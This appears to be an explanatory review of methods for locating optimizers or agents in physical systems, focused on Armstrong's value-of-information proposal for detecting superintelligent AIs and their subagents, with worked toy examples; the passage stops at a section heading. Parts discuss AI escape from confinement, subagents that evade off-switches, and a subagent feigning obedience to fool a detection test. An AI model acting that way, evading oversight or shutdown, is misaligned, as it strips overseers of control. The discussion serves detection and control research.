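# Finding optimizers in physical systems by the value of information

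## The problem of finding an optimizer in a physical description

An optimizer is a part of the world that steers other parts toward a narrow set of outcomes. For example, a carpenter takes planks that could be arranged in many ways and makes a table, and a chess program takes a game that could unfold in many ways and tends to win it. People recognize these optimizers easily because they already know what carpenters and computers look like. The location problem is to find the optimizer without that knowledge, given only an unlabeled description of where all the matter is and how it moves.

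Much of the literature is about finding agents, meaning roughly optimizers that perceive, act and pursue goals. People who worry about AI have a practical motive for this. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, argues in *Defining agents* that a formal criterion could, at least in theory, be used to determine whether an AI system contains an agent, and that finding the agent would probably mean finding where the system represents its values. In *Detecting agents and subagents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2015) proposed defining the agent by its importance instead of its inner workings, as whatever part of the world at one moment is most valuable to know about, or most valuable to change.

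### A world without labels

Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, asks what makes some volumes of space agents when the laws of physics are the same in all of them. A volume that contains a human differs in some way that matters from one that does not. For example, volumes without humans or other agents are usually far less dangerous.

Biehl works with toy universes to avoid the complications of real physics. Each one is a set of variables that update together, step by step, under a fixed and possibly random rule. The best-known example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, where every cell follows the same rule about its neighbours. A small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across this grid, though the rule is defined only in terms of cells. Biehl and Polani (2017) point out in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*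 that the rule completely determines what happens, which seems to leave no room for anything in the grid to act.

A time slice is the complete physical state of the world at one moment, such as the whole grid at step 100. A region is a chosen part of a time slice, such as the cells a glider occupies, and is described by the variables inside it.

Even finding the things that might be agents is hard. Some methods pick out interesting structures in each time slice separately and then match them from one slice to the next. These methods fail when two gliders collide and a glider comes out, because they don't determine which of the original gliders it is, if either. Biehl's measure applies to whole patterns across space and time, and counts a pattern as a thing if every part of it makes every other part more probable. Organisms should do well on this measure because half an organism is much rarer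 than a whole one. Biehl acknowledges that soap bubbles also do well, and his thesis leaves the pursuit of goals for later work, so the measure can be used to find things but not yet to identify which of them are optimizers.

### Why the textbook picture does not help

The usual definition of an agent, as something with sensors, actuators and a goal, assumes that we already know the agent's boundary. The textbook chapter *Physical AI* (2026), for example, describes a physical agent as a fairly independent unit with a goal, which perceives its surroundings, chooses something it is able to do, acts on the surroundings and adjusts to the result. This definition works well for an engineer, who knows which machine is the robot because she built it. But "perceives" and "acts" depend on where she draws the robot's boundary. A signal counts as perception if it crosses the boundary inward and as action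 if it crosses outward. Without a boundary, there are only particles pushing on other particles, and neither word applies.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, with button presses as input and pixels as output, and no part of him is in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, so she has no well-defined input and output channels. If the world holds a second copy of Emmy, with the same experiences and source code, then whether she controls one body or two depends on where one draws the boundary around her. The standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, whereas the problem of locating an optimizer in a physical description concerns agents like Emmy.

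*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no neutral rule determines an agent's boundary. It takes a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal, and it claims that each of these four parts needs a choice from outside. Whether a person's boundary includes the stick in her hand depends on what she is doing with it. A learning program can defensibly be defined with or without its random number generator, and quantities as basic as the program's best policy can change with that choice. Attributing a goal also requires a choice. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves just like a device with that goal, and a rock can be described as achieving the goal of rolling downhill.

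The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues say that a formal proof is still to come. It is also a smaller problem for locating agents than it sounds, because whether the stick counts as part of the person changes the agent's boundary only by the length of the stick. The argument does show, fairly convincingly, that a location method has to supply some standard of its own and should state it openly.

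Researchers have often supplied the boundary by hand. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) studies small simulated creatures and treats a predefined set of nodes as the agent, while conceding that researchers cannot always draw an agent's borders in advance. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain that modellers often assume the causal model of an agent without much justification. Their own method finds agents from data, though only relative to a choice of variables. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) goes further by deriving the boundary. It defines the best description of an agent as the choice of boundary and internal encoding that together maximise certain measures of intelligence and consciousness. This answers the question of where the agent is, but anyone who doubts that the measures capture intelligence has no reason to trust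 the boundary.

### A system can optimize without containing an optimizer

Optimization can also happen in a system without any part of the system doing it. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, uses the term "optimizing system" for a whole system that moves toward a small target set from many starting points despite disturbance. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it ends at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts, even if it is nudged on the way down. But neither the ball nor the valley is steering the other. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the whole is still an optimizing system, but it now also seems to contain an optimizer. It is also more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a fence.

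"Is this system optimizing?" and "which part is the optimizer?" are separate questions. Someone can answer the first by watching where the system goes from various starting points, without identifying a part that does the optimizing. The second asks for a location and may have no answer. Flint thinks it generally has none, and compares it to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. He would rather drop the concept of an optimizer and ask only about whole systems. That seems too hasty for cases like the robot, where he grants that one can roughly separate the part that optimizes from the part that gets optimized.

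Dovetail's page *Optimizer* gives a simple test for when it makes sense to locate optimization in a region. If two states of the world differ only inside that region, and one leads to optimization while the other does not, that is good evidence that the region is responsible. For example, if a pile of scrap replaces the working robot and everything else stays the same, the ball no longer reaches the bottom once the fence is put up. The page also raises a difficulty. One could construct systems where changing any single part produces optimization but changing any larger collection of parts produces none, so responsibility does not add up over regions in any sensible way. A more everyday problem is that the test finds parts that optimization depends on, and there are usually a great many of them. The robot's battery passes, for instance, because a charged battery and a flat one differ only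 inside the battery, and whether the ball reaches the bottom depends on which one is in the robot.

### Uncertainty, intervention and value

Improving on that test requires specifying how much a region matters and to whom. The necessary ideas come from information theory, causal inference and decision analysis.

They all start from probability, understood as an observer's uncertainty. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a complete time slice determines the future, and someone who knew the whole slice and could do the calculations would be certain about what comes next. Probabilities describe the uncertainty of observers who know less. In *Information Theory*, Ghahramani (2000) gives the example that he may be very uncertain about tomorrow's weather while a meteorologist is not, although the weather is the same for both of them.

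Entropy measures how much uncertainty there is. The idea goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, and for a variable X with possible values x it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in units of bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In Ghahramani's illustration a dinner guest has forgotten which of 32 apartments his friend lives in. With all 32 equally likely, the entropy is 5 bits. A neighbour mentions that the friend lives on the top floor, which has 8 apartments, and 3 bits remain. The neighbour has supplied 2 bits.

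Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. The building has four floors of 8 apartments each, so whichever floor the neighbour names, 3 bits remain, and the mutual information between floor and apartment is 2 bits. The formula gives the same number with X and Y swapped. This is convenient for calculation but it means that mutual information has no direction, and cannot tell a cause from an effect or from a mere symptom.

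The classic illustration is the barometer, which the encyclopedia entry *Probabilistic Causation* takes from a 1969 work by Jeffrey. When air pressure drops, the barometer falls, and shortly afterwards there is a storm. Suppose the pressure drops on 30% of days, and that the barometer falls and a storm comes on exactly those days. An observer who sees a low reading should then be certain of a storm. An observer who opens the case and pushes the needle down should expect a storm with probability 30%, the same as before. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of modern causal inference, marks the difference with a "do-operator":

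P(storm | reading = low) = 1, but P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.3.

The plain bar means that someone observes the variable. "Do" means that someone sets it from outside, which cuts its dependence on whatever normally determines it and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Pearl (2022) calls these seeing and doing in his lecture slides. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof of the general case, in which a common cause with probability p fully determines two effects. Seeing one effect raises the probability of the other to 1, while forcing it leaves that probability at p. In the barometer example, reading the needle removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the storm, but moving the needle has no effect on the storm.

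Bits also take no account of whether anybody cares. The value of information does, and Ronald Howard worked it out for decision analysis in 1966. It is the expected result of the best choice made with the information, minus the expected result of the best choice made without it:

value of Y = E[ max over a of E(U | a, Y) ] − max over a of E(U | a),

where a runs over the available choices, U is the result and E is an average over whatever is still uncertain. Suppose a storm would destroy a $100 dinghy left at its mooring, and hauling the dinghy out costs $10.

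- Without the barometer: mooring it loses $30 on average and hauling it out costs $10, so the best expected result is −$10.
- With the barometer: the owner hauls it out only before storms, for an expected result of 0.3 × (−$10) = −$3.

The barometer reading is worth $7. The dinghy owner is an example of an evaluator, an imagined observer who has beliefs and a goal and for whom knowing or changing something has value.

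*The Value of Information and Control*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, states that this quantity is never negative, since the evaluator can always ignore what she learns, and that it is zero if she would do the same thing whatever she learned. If hauling out cost $150 instead of $10, the owner would leave the dinghy at its mooring in all weathers. The barometer would still provide 0.88 bits of information about the storm, but that information would have no value to the owner.

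The same section defines a value of control, the improvement from being able to set a variable instead of leaving it to chance. An owner who could keep the air pressure high would go from −$10 to $0, a gain of $10, more than any forecast could give her. But control can also make the result worse. An owner who relies on the barometer and then has to set its needle blindly loses her forecast and goes from −$3 to −$10. Poole and Mackworth give a similar example with a fire alarm. Deciding whether to make smoke, without knowing whether there is a fire, lowers the expected result from −22.6 to −23.2 because smoke is no longer evidence of fire.

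These tools can score a region by how much it matters to an evaluator, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean the region contains an optimizer. Some cases are hard for nearly every method. It would be extremely valuable to know about a volcano that is about to erupt, and to change it if anyone could, but the volcano isn't steering toward anything. A market moves goods and prices in fairly predictable directions, but no one can point to a single place where this happens. An agent may also be hidden from view. Armstrong remarks that it would be easy to hide one in the natural movements of the solar system, and very hard even to define what a searcher should be looking for.

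## The proposal: find what is most valuable to know or to change

Armstrong grants that an agent could easily hide, so he looks only for the kind people worry about, a superintelligent AI with a major effect on the world. In *Detecting agents and subagents*, he remarks that if half the sky suddenly turned into space colonisation equipment, there would probably be an AI somewhere up there. The post tries to formalise that intuition.

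It belongs to a series that came out of a two-day solitary retreat. In his index to the series, *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015), Armstrong says he began by listing the standard reasons for dismissing an AI control proposal, including that it isn't well defined. His working rule was that anyone who wants something from an AI has to define it and then code it, and can't assume it will happen without that work.

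### Reduced impact in reverse

The idea behind the definition is older than the post. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong wanted an AI that would do a small job, such as making a few paperclips, and otherwise leave the world roughly as it was. He started from the example of a game against the chess computer Deep Blue, in which he could predict very little of the play but knew he would lose. Likewise, someone who faces a superintelligent AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips can ignore who the next US president will be, because the AI's goal determines the outcome. An AI with reduced impact should be the opposite case. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), also by Armstrong, proposes that people should be able to predict the future fairly accurately without knowing whether such an AI had ever been turned on.

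Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give a formula for this. A signal through a wire turns the AI on, and the wire runs through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Call it X if the signal gets through and ¬X if it doesn't. The AI then pays a penalty of

R = max over u′ and S of | E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X) |,

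where u′ runs over a large collection of goals that someone might have, and S over sets of other facts about the world. In other words, find the goal and the background facts for which learning "the AI is on" shifts the expected result the most, and penalise the AI by the size of that shift. Suppose one of the goals is a healthy North Sea, which scores 0.60 on average with the AI off. If it scores 0.59 with the AI on, that goal adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the AI plans to boil the sea, the difference is 0.60, and the AI can't make up for it by leaving the stock exchange alone, because R takes the largest difference and not the average.

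Detection reverses this. The designers of a low-impact AI know which event to ask about and try to reduce its importance, while a searcher looks for whatever has the highest importance without knowing where the AI is or whether there is one. Searching is harder because the designers compare only two cases, separated by a wire they built, whereas the searcher has to compare every region with every other and decide what the alternative to each would be.

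### The evaluator and its message

In a slice of space-time around the moment when someone turns on a superintelligent agent, the agent is the most relevant thing for predicting the future. Armstrong therefore defines the agent as whatever is most valuable to know about or to change. These two tests can give different results. A printout of the AI's plan in a locked drawer would be about as valuable to read as the plan in the AI's memory, but altering the printout would achieve nothing.

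Information has to be valuable to someone, so Armstrong imagines an agent, A, that wants only to gather resources. A receives the details of the whole slice but can do nothing except pass a limited amount of that information to another copy of itself, which can act. The searcher then looks at what A passed on. The limit is needed because A would otherwise send everything, and the searcher would not learn which parts mattered. With room for very little, A has to leave out the weather and the football results, but Armstrong expects it would almost certainly include the existence of an enemy agent.

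The message should consist of pieces of the slice. If A could write anything, it might work out the best plan for its copy and send that instead, and the searcher couldn't learn where the enemy is from a message like "hide under the ice of Europa."

A wants resources because an evaluator with an ordinary goal would overlook too much. One that cared only about whales might ignore an AI that was quietly converting the Sahara into computers. Agents with large ambitions nearly always need matter and energy, so almost all of them are rivals to an evaluator that wants these for itself. This includes well-meaning agents. When a commenter asked whether a friendly AI would be less greedy, the reply was that it could well be ruthless and calculating in pursuit of good goals. A would presumably report a benevolent superintelligence just as it would a hostile one.

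An agent can want resources before it knows what it will use them for. Armstrong had described such an agent about six hours earlier, in *Resource gathering and precorriged agents* (2015). The agent has a 50% chance of wanting some goal u, such as more paperclips, and a 50% chance of wanting its exact opposite. A future observation that it can't influence, perhaps of a distant galaxy, will decide which. Making a paperclip today gains the agent 1 if it turns out to like paperclips and loses it 1 if it turns out to hate them, so on average it gains nothing. But a factory that can make or destroy 1,000 paperclips is worth 1,000 in either case. The agent therefore accumulates power while it waits for the observation.

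This agent still isn't neutral. Armstrong points out that it would very much want to be president of a world committee on the proper number of paperclips, but wouldn't care much about the equivalent post for staples. His better version is uncertain over all sorts of goals, with each goal exactly as probable as its opposite. Somebody still has to choose the probabilities, and if the goals are all slight variations on paperclips, the agent will have the same bias. Armstrong suggests giving simpler goals more weight. The choice matters for detection because any bias in the evaluator also biases the search. An evaluator preoccupied with paperclips would use its few bits to send information that helps control the number of paperclips.

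To test what is most valuable to change, the searcher lets A flip some bits of the real world, at least conceptually, and looks at which ones it picks. One would expect A to change its rival's goal or power supply. Armstrong also suggests letting A plant hypothetical bombs around the world, and expects that it would use each one to eliminate a rival. One advantage of bombs over flips seems to be that they can only destroy. With enough flips, A might ignore its rival and create a servant in the memory of an idle data centre, and the flipped bits would then mark a place where there had been no agent.

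A also mustn't be too good at predicting physical events. If A knew the position of every atom and could calculate all the consequences, it might find a single air molecule whose displacement would lead, weeks later, to a storm over its rival's power station. That molecule would be among the most valuable things in the world to change. Armstrong had encountered a version of this problem in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He wrote that, for someone who wants to keep track of everything, the name of the plant in his back garden is as important as the name of the next president, since the plant disturbs the particles around it and the disturbance reaches the sun within eight minutes.

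He avoids this problem by assuming that the AI can't predict chaotic effects and works with averages such as temperature and pressure. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly count only the effects that one could predict in advance. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits and as a result swings a very close election. They don't call this high impact, because all sorts of minor things could have swung an election that close. For detection, A therefore needs a deliberately coarse view of the world, and the 2015 post doesn't specify how coarse.

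### Following importance through time

Armstrong also imagines moving the slice forward from the past. Years before anyone builds a superintelligent AI, importance might be spread across several laboratories, a chip factory and a government ministry. As the date approaches, importance concentrates in the run-up to the AI's creation. It peaks when the AI is created, or when it escapes if its makers had confined it.

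If the AI's importance later drops suddenly, either the AI has failed or it has created a subagent, another agent that carries out its task. A sudden jump in importance from one location to another suggests a subagent. For example, a machine in Oslo might go from overwhelmingly important to nearly irrelevant while a launch site in Kazakhstan does the reverse. The jump is not proof, because a stronger, unrelated AI that destroyed the first one would also cause it.

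Subagents matter a good deal in practice. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (September 2015), Armstrong writes that installing an off button is trivial, but turning off the original AI is of little value once it has created subagents to do its work. A searcher who stopped after finding the original AI would miss these subagents.

The relation between two agents should also show up in how much A values information about them. A powerful subagent is strong evidence that a powerful agent existed earlier, so knowing about both should be worth less than the sum of their separate values. Suppose that knowing about the old agent is worth 80 to A and knowing about the new one is worth 70. If the two facts were unrelated, the pair might be worth around 150. If the old agent made the new one, the pair might be worth 90. But the pair could also be worth 90 if the agents were unrelated rivals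 and the same precaution worked against both. Armstrong proposes a further comparison with a world in which a "thermodynamic miracle", an absurdly improbable but physically possible fluctuation, has reversed the subagent's motivation. In that world, A can no longer infer what the new agent wants from the old agent's goal.

We can also tell whether the maker still controls its subagent by asking how valuable it would be to change the maker's goal in a slice after the subagent exists. The change is very valuable if the subagent takes orders, because it then reaches the subagent as well, but it does little if the maker has lost control.

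This is clever, but it tests whether the maker would keep control after somebody altered its goal, which isn't quite the same as having control now. A careful AI could build a subagent that obeys every order until it notices that someone has tampered with its maker. Changing the maker's goal would then gain A nothing, so the subagent would wrongly look independent.

### Machine, builder or teacher

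Fixing a time slice also helps in deciding whom to credit. Suppose a machine remakes the solar system. An engineer built the machine, and 30 years earlier a teacher got the engineer interested in mathematics. The history of the event includes all three, and each was necessary for it to happen, but a time slice leaves that history out.

Whether the teacher, the engineer or the machine deserves the credit depends on the date of the slice. In a slice from the teacher's classroom, the machine doesn't exist yet. The teacher may rank fairly high there, but probably not very high, since countless other things could still put the engineer on or off her path. A week before the launch, the engineer is likely to be near the top. An hour after the launch, if the machine no longer takes instructions, changing her mind would achieve nothing, and the machine ranks first.

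This only partly settles the matter. At the moment the AI is switched on, the engineer is still a competitor, because her hand is on the switch. In the arrangement that Armstrong and Levinstein describe, a wire is an even more awkward competitor, because everything depends on whether a signal gets through it. While the signal is in transit, A could prevent everything the AI would ever do by blocking the signal, which might take only a bit or two. By the test of what is most valuable to change, the wire then does at least as well as the AI, and it is much easier to change. A moment later the wire hardly matters, so a searcher would do better to take many slices after the switch-on and look for something that stays important.

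Kenton and colleagues separate machine from builder differently, defining an agent as something that would adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat carries on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would probably have designed it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, for most AI systems trained by trial and error, they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished, frozen system. In a slice taken after training, the creation process is over, and Armstrong's method would identify the frozen system if that was what mattered, which is more useful to someone who wants to know what to switch off.

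### Agents or important things

Armstrong admits that his definition doesn't exactly identify agents, but argues that anything it picks out by mistake must also be very important. This is a sensible reason to use the method in a search, because someone looking for a rogue AI would still benefit from finding a leaking vial of smallpox or a meteor on its way to Earth. But it is a weak defence of a definition of agents. The method picks whatever is most important, so its mistakes will be important too, and the same would be true of a method for finding important things that was never meant to find agents.

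The defence also doesn't help with the agents that the method misses, which are nearly all of them, including every mouse, most people and any chess program with no influence beyond the board. Armstrong can accept this because he is looking for superintelligent agents. A more serious worry is that the defence works only if A's ranking agrees with what people mean by "important". Armstrong (2016), in *Tackling the subagent problem*, names this as one of the tricky parts. If the formal definition of importance doesn't match the informal one, the method could pick out something nobody has reason to care about, such as the president of the paperclip committee.

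A commenter on *Detecting agents and subagents* wrote that its definition was "really a definition of powerful things", though still extremely relevant. The commenter instead defined the agency of a part of the world as the degree to which good models of that part predict its behaviour in terms of high-level effects on its surroundings. A good model is unusually accurate for how simple it is, as "spherical" is for the shape of the Earth. A full account of a chess computer's circuits would predict every move but run to millions of lines, whereas "it will win" is three words long and predicts how the game ends. Very simple systems can't have much agency on this definition, because a complete physical description of them is already short and talk of motives hardly improves on it. Agency also depends on the surroundings, so a chess program has a lot of it when connected to a game and little when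 it isn't.

This recovers part of Armstrong's 2012 argument that was missing by 2015. His knowledge of Deep Blue was a short description of where the game would end, and the most important fact in his argument was the AI's motivation. In the later definition, the most important thing is a part of the slice, which can be very important without having any motivation.

The rival has its own weaknesses. The commenter concedes that it replaces one difficult notion with several imprecise ones, and gives no formula. It still depends partly on power, since giving someone an army increases their agency, and the commenter wasn't sure whether that was desirable. It also can't locate anything by itself, because it scores a part of the world that somebody has already singled out. A searcher could reasonably use both, making a shortlist by importance and then checking which items are easiest to predict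 by what they bring about.

Six months later Armstrong more or less accepted the objection. He wrote in *The subagent problem is really hard* that his attempt to detect subagents "more properly detects influential decisions", and creating a subagent could be one such decision. By then he thought it almost impossible to define a subagent. He asked whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that run on different computers and occasionally communicate. He added that a pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer.

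Influence is still worth detecting, and Armstrong says that being able to limit subagents' influence is certainly a positive. But the subagents would continue to exist, and they could exploit any hole in the definition of influence.

In 2016 Armstrong tried to define subagents in terms of information processing. In the example, an AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. Before going to sleep, Clippy leaves a simple robot to open a door. A few seconds after Clippy falls asleep, an announcement gives the paperclip's location. A robot that picks a door at random gets the paperclip 1% of the time, and a robot that uses the announcement gets it every time.

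Armstrong then adds a human guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, a robot with a cannon has to know where he is standing, and a robot with neither has to negotiate with him, seduce him or trick him. If all three get past him, they have the same influence over who ends up with the paperclip, so a ranking by importance could treat them as equals, even though the third robot had to process far more information than the first. Armstrong hoped to turn such differences into a scale, with a robot that chooses at random near the bottom and a robot that Clippy fully controls at the top. He thought this would probably fail too "without something more".

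## Scoring a region by what knowing it tells you

*Detecting agents and subagents* gives no formula for Armstrong's phrase "most valuable to know about", and at least three reconstructions fit his description: (a) counting the bits a region carries about the future, (b) measuring what those bits are worth to someone who has to make a choice, or (c) looking at what someone would communicate if they could communicate very little. Each gives a region a knowledge score, which measures how much prediction or choice improves when someone learns the region's state.

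### Two valleys

A toy world shows how the versions differ. It has two valleys of eight cells each, and every cell starts randomly on or off. A controller overlooking the first valley holds a 2-bit goal that selects one of four patterns, and in the next step it sets the valley's cells to that pattern. A volcano overlooking the second valley erupts in the same step and covers the cells there in one of four ash patterns, determined by its own 2-bit state. A record in a drawer elsewhere holds an exact copy of the controller's goal but has no effect on anything.

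Suppose the four goals are equally likely, the four volcanic states are equally likely, and the goal is independent of the volcanic state. Let "the future" mean the patterns in both valleys after the step. There are 4 × 4 = 16 equally likely futures, so an evaluator who knows how this world works but not its current state starts with 4 bits of uncertainty about the future.

### Version (a): bits about the future

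The simplest score is the mutual information between a region's state X and the future F:

score(X) = I(X; F) = H(F) − H(F | X).

Learning the controller's goal removes the uncertainty about the first valley but not the second. That leaves 2 of the 4 bits, so the controller scores 2. The volcano also scores 2, because learning its state removes the uncertainty about the second valley. The record scores 2 because reading it reveals the controller's goal. The sixteen cells score 0, even though the evaluator wants to predict them, because the controller and the volcano are about to overwrite them.

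Version (a) therefore distinguishes things that matter to the future from things that don't, but it can't distinguish an optimizer from a natural disaster or a piece of paper. This is partly because mutual information is symmetric. As Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby point out in *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001), past data provide exactly as much information about future data as future data provide about past data. A score based on mutual information can't depend on whether a region produces the pattern or merely matches it.

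Meteorologists have run this kind of search for decades. *Predictability and targeted observations*, a paper from the European weather centre ECMWF, defines targeting as locating the regions where extra observations would most improve a forecast. Choi (2013), in *Mutual Information-Based Planning for Informative Windowed Forecasting of Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, scores possible measurements by their mutual information with the quantities to be forecast. He describes one use in which sensors are deployed within the next 24 hours to improve a forecast for three to five days later. The regions these searches select are patches of air in which small errors grow quickly, which makes them worth observing even though they are not optimizers.

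### Version (b): what the bits are worth

The second version applies the value of information from the dinghy example to a region:

score(X) = E[ max over a of E(U | a, X) ] − max over a of E(U | a).

Suppose the evaluator bets on the pattern in each valley and wins 1 for each correct bet. A blind guess is right with probability 0.25. If she first learns the controller's goal, she is certain to win the bet on its valley, so her expected payoff there rises from 0.25 to 1, and the controller scores the difference, 0.75. The volcano and the record also score 0.75.

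Multiplying the stakes in the volcano's valley by ten raises the volcano's score to 7.5, while the controller and the record stay at 0.75. Nothing in either valley has changed, and version (a) still gives all three 2 bits. If the higher stakes are in the controller's valley instead, the controller and its record score highest. The ranking in version (b) depends partly on the evaluator, which is why Armstrong was so careful about what his evaluator should want.

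Version (a) is version (b) with a particular evaluator. Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, considers a forecaster who only states probabilities and whose loss is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. For her, the value of prediction is exactly the mutual information. Her loss doesn't depend on which valley she predicts correctly, and she can't affect either one.

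Two regions can carry the same amount of information but differ in value, even when the stakes are equal. Suppose one memory cell holds the first bit of the controller's goal. Elsewhere, a noisy copy of the whole goal is right 81% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the three wrong goals. Each carries about 1 bit of information about the valley, but the memory cell raises the chance of winning the bet from 0.25 to 0.5, while the noisy copy raises it from 0.25 to 0.81. The noisy copy still can't be worth more than the record, because, as Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents points out, the value of exact information is an upper limit on the value of any noisy version of it.

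Another problem with version (b) is that it gives a score of 0, the same as the noise in the cells, to an AI so far ahead of everybody else that no precaution against it makes any difference. Knowing about such an AI gives the evaluator no reason to act differently. Armstrong's evaluator avoids this problem only if its active copy can still do something useful, such as using up some resources before the AI gets to them. Version (a) doesn't have this problem, since a forecaster can correctly predict a disaster she can't prevent.

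### Version (c): the best short message

The third version is the closest to Armstrong's own description of A and its short message to its copy. If the limit is k bits, there are at most 2^k different messages, and the best A can do is

value of k bits = max over m of E[ max over a of E(U | a, m) ] − max over a of E(U | a),

where m runs over all the rules for turning a slice into one of those messages. Belavkin, Pardalos and Principe (2024), in *Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case*, give essentially this formula, and credit most of the theory behind it to Ruslan Stratonovich and his colleagues in the 1960s.

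Suppose k = 2 and the stakes are equal. If A sends the controller's goal, the copy wins 1.25 on average instead of 0.5. No other rule does better, but some do as well. For example, suppose the patterns in each valley are numbered from 1 to 4. A sends the smaller of the goal's number and the number of the volcano's state, and the copy bets on that number in both valleys. If the goal is 3 and the volcano's state is 2, A sends 2 and the copy wins one bet. If the two numbers are the same, it wins both. The average is again 1.25, but the message doesn't describe the controller or the volcano, and a searcher who read it would not learn where anything was. This is why A's message has to consist of pieces of the slice.

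With that rule in place, version (c) scores combinations of regions, while versions (a) and (b) score regions one at a time. Given 4 bits, A sends the volcano's state and either the goal or the record, for a gain of 1.5. It never sends both the goal and the record, because the second would add nothing. A searcher who used version (a) or (b) and took two of the three tied regions could easily get the same 2 bits twice. But version (c) gives A no reason to prefer the goal to the record, which is a copy of it, so A may still send the record and lead the searcher to the drawer.

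The exact formula also takes a great deal of computation. Even in the toy world, where only 16 states matter, there are more than four billion rules for assigning four messages to them. Belavkin and colleagues consider the exact formula impractical and replace the limit on the number of messages with a limit on mutual information, which is far easier to handle. Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, reports Stratonovich's results that the replacement never gives a lower value than the exact formula and that the two agree asymptotically.

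But for very short messages, the two can differ widely. On a single valley, a real one-bit message can only narrow the choice to half of the patterns, so the copy wins 0.5. A limit of 1 bit of mutual information would allow the smudged copy, which wins 0.81. Armstrong wants A to be able to hold very little information, so the mutual information formula is least accurate in the case he cares about.

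### Seeing without predicting

All of these scores assume an evaluator who draws the right conclusions from what she learns. Xu separates two steps, perception and prediction, that the usual value of information combines. Perception, in his narrow sense, means acting on what one observes while ignoring what it implies about everything else, and prediction means working out those implications too.

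His example is a driver considering a move into the left lane. A truck in the next lane may be hiding another vehicle that is about to cut in. The truck brakes 10% of the time. A hidden vehicle cuts in 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the truck brakes. Staying in lane scores 0. Changing lanes scores 1 if the truck brakes and nothing cuts in, and -1 otherwise.

- A driver who doesn't look at the truck stays in lane, with an expected loss of 0.
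- A driver who sees the truck brake, but still puts the chance of a hidden vehicle at 15%, expects to gain 0.7 by changing lanes. In fact she loses 0.2 on average each time she does it. Since the truck brakes one time in ten, her expected loss overall is 0.02.
- A driver who also realises why trucks brake puts the chance at 60% and stays in lane, for an expected loss of 0.

The value of perception without prediction is therefore −0.02. Adding prediction is worth +0.02, so observing the truck neither helps nor harms a competent driver in this example. Xu proves that the value of prediction, and the value of perception and prediction together, can never be negative.

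The negative value is consistent with the rule that free information never hurts, because Xu's second driver doesn't meet one of the rule's conditions. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) traces the rule to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and sets out what it requires. The information must be free and true, the possible pieces of evidence must cover all the possibilities without overlapping, and the person must update her probabilities on whatever she learns. The second driver sees the truck brake but does not change her probability of a hidden vehicle, which violates the last condition.

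Even for an ideal chooser, the rule holds only on average. In one of Pettigrew's examples, sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Without more information, the chooser does better to stay in, because going out is worth only 7 on average. If she learns that it isn't raining, she goes out, since that is now worth 10 on average. If it then turns out to be windy, she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have got without the information. But being able to find out whether it is raining before she chooses raises her expected result from 8 to about 9.3.

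The condition about overlap matters for A's messages. Pettigrew describes a world in one of four equally likely states, arranged like numbers on a clock face, where the evidence rules out only the state opposite the true one. Someone in state 1 learns that the state isn't 3. If she takes this at face value, she considers 1, 2 and 4 equally likely, so she accepts a bet on "even" that wins 4 or loses 6. She loses, and in every other state she would also bet on the wrong parity and lose. If she had known how the evidence worked, she could have inferred from "not 3" that the state was 1. Similarly, A's copy has to consider why A sent this piece of the slice and not another. If A always reports the greatest threat, a message about a volcano also implies that no rival is more dangerous than the volcano.

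Xu uses his measures to rank the other agents on the road, because a self-driving car may not have enough computing power to follow all of them. He measures an agent's importance by what observing it adds, either when the car has observed no other agents or when it has already observed all the others. The two results can differ a great deal. In the toy world, the controller is worth 0.75 to an evaluator who has learned nothing yet, and 0 to one who has just read the record. This is a good way to rank agents, but Xu starts from a list of them, and the formula would also rank the volcano if someone put it on the list.

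### How big, how far ahead, and which future

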